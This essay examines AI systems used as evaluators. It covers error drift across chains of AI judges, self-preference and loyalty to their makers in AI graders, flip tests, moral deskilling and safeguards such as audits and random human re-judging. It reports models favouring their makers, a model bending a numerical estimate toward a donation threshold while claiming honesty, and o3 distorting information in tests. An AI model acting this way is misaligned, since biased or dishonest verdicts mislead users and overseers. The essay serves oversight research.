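Neither Forethought nor the post gives a documented case of these risks occurring at scale. Forethought doubts that discouraging early tools would prevent lock-in, because some tool will be first whatever cautious people do. It suggests that people worried about lock-in might do better to build the early tools themselves.

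### When AI systems set the standard for AI systems

A developer who has no answer key might ask a trusted AI system to provide one. But the developer still has to know whether that system's judgements are right, and using another system to check them raises the same question about the second system. Forethought calls this a regress problem, and asks how to ensure that small errors in the first system shrink rather than grow as each system trains the next.

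A simple model shows why this is hard to monitor. Suppose each new evaluator learns yes-or-no verdicts from the previous one, keeps a share *k* of its errors, and adds new errors on another 2% of cases:

new error rate = *k* × old error rate + 2%

The first evaluator is wrong in 2% of cases.

| | Evaluators that correct half of the old errors (*k* = 0.5) | Evaluators that correct none (*k* = 1) |
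|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the fifth evaluator | 3.9% | 10% |
| How often the fifth disagrees with the fourth | 3.9% | 2% |

The evaluators in the last column get steadily worse, even though each agrees with its predecessor 98% of the time. The other series looks less stable because correcting an old error counts as a disagreement. A developer who compared each new evaluator only with the previous one would therefore prefer the series that was getting worse.

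Comparing each evaluator with fresh human judgements would expose the difference, at least where people judge well. However, Forethought expects human judgement to become disproportionately expensive as AI systems take over the rest of the development work. Most of the developer's spending would then go to human judgement, the one step it could skip without any visible effect.

### Judges with a stake in the case

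Courts try to keep judges off cases in which they have an interest, but AI evaluators often assess text that their own underlying model wrote, or complaints about the company that built them.

A model that ranks its own answer first may have given the best answer, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 study of AI systems that grade medical answers, compares the rank each model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias only slightly. The bias therefore seems to come from something in the answers themselves, perhaps a familiar style, and hiding the models' names does little to reduce it.

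Some apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that an AI judge is more likely to choose a wrong answer when the question is hard, whether or not the judge wrote it. It proposes measuring favouritism by how much more often a judge prefers its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model.

Loyalty to a company is a different matter from liking one's own style. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them, using 25 kinds of question. Other models scored how favourable each reply was. In simplified form, the analysis treated each score as a sum:

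favourability = average + model's usual generosity + effect of the story + effect of the question + grader's leniency + partiality

The last term applies when the story is about the model's own maker. A partiality of 1 would mean the model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
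| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models' bias towards their own company is clear for the top four companies, though small for two of them. At each of those four, the newest model was the least biased. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias, caused it by accident, or done neither. They found no such bias when models graded other models' replies without being told who had made them, so hiding names may reduce loyalty to a company more than it reduces a model's preference for its own style.

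Forethought recommends "flip tests", which swap the names in otherwise identical cases. To run one on Meta's moderation software, an auditor could take a few thousand posts accusing Meta of ignoring fraud and replace "Meta" with the name of a rival. If the software removed noticeably more of the posts about Meta, it would be biased in Meta's favour. A user whose post was removed could not show this alone, because she would see the verdict on only one version.

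In one test from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

In another test, closer to an evaluator's job, Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade, all written by one model but labelled as coming from several. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" than to answers labelled "GPT-4o", and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected their grades. Telling them to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The researchers note that the effects were often small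 and warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

Reading an AI evaluator's reasoning is not a reliable check either. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. When the donation required an answer below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and worked down to 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest estimate. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had sometimes deliberately withheld or distorted information in tests.

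Flip tests have limits. Sometimes the verdict should change with the name, since an accusation may be true of one company and false of another. The result can also depend on how the operator has set up the model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the company associated with whatever identity they were given, and when told they were a fictional model called Kingo, they preferred Kingo's fictional maker. An auditor therefore has to test the evaluator with the instructions it uses in practice. Flip tests also cannot reveal a preference for a familiar writing style, because swapping the names leaves the style unchanged.

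### Losing the practice of judging

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), argued that machines could weaken people's moral skills even if they worked well. Following Aristotle, she held that people learn good judgement by facing real situations, noticing what matters, acting and seeing what follows. If machines take over those situations, people who have the skill lose practice and others never acquire it. One of her examples was care work. Looking after a sick parent can teach patience and attention to another person's needs, and a family that leaves all the care to a robot may learn neither.

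She did not think this outcome was inevitable. Technology can also create opportunities to practise moral skills, and she thought its effect would depend on how people designed and used it.

The best recent evidence comes from other skills. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

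Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand school students in Turkey and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025. Students who practised maths with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. This is encouraging for designs like the Socratic assistant, though the findings may not apply to moral judgement.

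People need moral judgement to tell whether an evaluator is judging well, so losing it would matter more than losing a skill they no longer need, such as long division. Most people learn it mostly from family, friends and colleagues rather than by moderating posts, so a chatbot that settles someone's quarrels for years threatens more of their practice than a platform's software does. The exception is professional reviewers, who do learn by moderating posts and whom a platform would need if it ever had to take the work back from its software.

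### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because the institutions depend on them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. This dependence gives people some power even where they have no vote. If AI systems did most of the work, an institution could keep its formal rules and still have less reason to act on what people wanted.

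Human reviewers can refuse to enforce a rule they find cruel, or speak to a newspaper, as some of Meta's employees did. If a platform replaces them with software, its managers can enforce a bad rule without persuading anyone to carry it out. Courts lose a similar check if they stop using juries, because jurors sometimes refuse to convict under a law they think is unjust.

Institutions can depend on people and still treat them badly, as the history of forced labour shows. A platform without human moderators would also still need users and advertisers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that losses in one area make losses elsewhere more likely. For example, a company that needs fewer workers may have more money to spend on influencing lawmakers, while the state relies less on taxes from wages. They argue mainly from history and incentives, and they give no way to measure how much power people lose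 when an institution automates one kind of judgement.

### Safeguards against unchecked verdicts

Reviewing individual cases does little to address most of these problems, because they show up only across many verdicts or over several years. Four other safeguards target these patterns.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audits open to outsiders | Favouritism towards the maker, and trusted tools that are worse than their rivals | Errors on questions where the auditors have no answer key either |
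| Several independent evaluators | One model's peculiarities and loyalties | Mistakes and tastes that the models share |
| Random human re-judging | Drift away from human judgement | Rare errors, and mistakes that people also make |
| Expiry dates on delegation | Trust that has outlasted the evidence for it | Harm done before the date |

Forethought wants outsiders to be able to examine how a tool works and measure what it does, so that they can use the record to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Small non-profits could do much of this, since testing a tool may cost far less than building one. Forethought also suggests varying the tests, so that developers do not train their models to pass a familiar set. An audit would be a good way to find out whether a news checker talks down its rivals. It would be much less useful for the adviser that relieves people's guilt, because the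 auditors would need their own view of how much guilt each user deserved. Forethought admits it has no clear picture of how to solve that problem.

Using several evaluators helps most when they come from different companies, since loyalty to one company is then unlikely to decide a case. The protection is limited because models often make the same errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes evidence that evaluators favour models from their own family and models that work similarly to them.

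Disagreement between evaluators is still useful because it shows which cases need a person. Zhang and colleagues found that the rules were often faulty in the scenarios on which models differed most. But reviewing these cases could be a lot of work. If three evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts and each pair agrees 70% of the time, all three agree in only 55% of cases, and people would have to settle the other 45%. These figures are for hard cases, and evaluators would presumably agree more often about ordinary posts.

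A platform could have people re-judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's verdicts. Suppose it rechecks 1,000 of its million decisions each year, and people disagree with 50 verdicts one year and 80 the next. A rise that large would rarely happen by chance, so the platform would have good reason to look for a cause. At ten minutes per post, the reviewers would need about 167 hours a year, and the work would keep them in some practice at judging.

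Reviewers using the same sample could easily miss a serious injustice to a small group. If 1% of posts are in one dialect, the sample will contain about ten of them. Even if the software wrongly removes 30% of posts in that dialect, the reviewers will see only about three such mistakes among all the others. A separate sample of 300 posts in the dialect would contain about 90 such mistakes. The reviewers also have to know the dialect. They should discuss hard cases and write down their reasons, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that quick individual ratings were unstable.

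A platform's or agency's permission to use an AI evaluator could expire after, say, two years unless somebody reviewed the evidence and renewed it. Those who wanted to keep the software would have to justify it, and rivals would get a regular chance to compete. People could also reconsider the rules, which may have come to seem unjust.

Renewing powers that have an expiry date can become a habit. The US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then extended them repeatedly before they lapsed in 2020. The pressure to renew could be stronger with an AI evaluator, because after two years there may be nobody left to do the work, as reportedly happened with some of Meta's moderation teams. A platform that wanted to be able to let the evaluator's authority expire would have to keep enough trained reviewers on ordinary cases throughout, paying them for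 work the software could do more cheaply.
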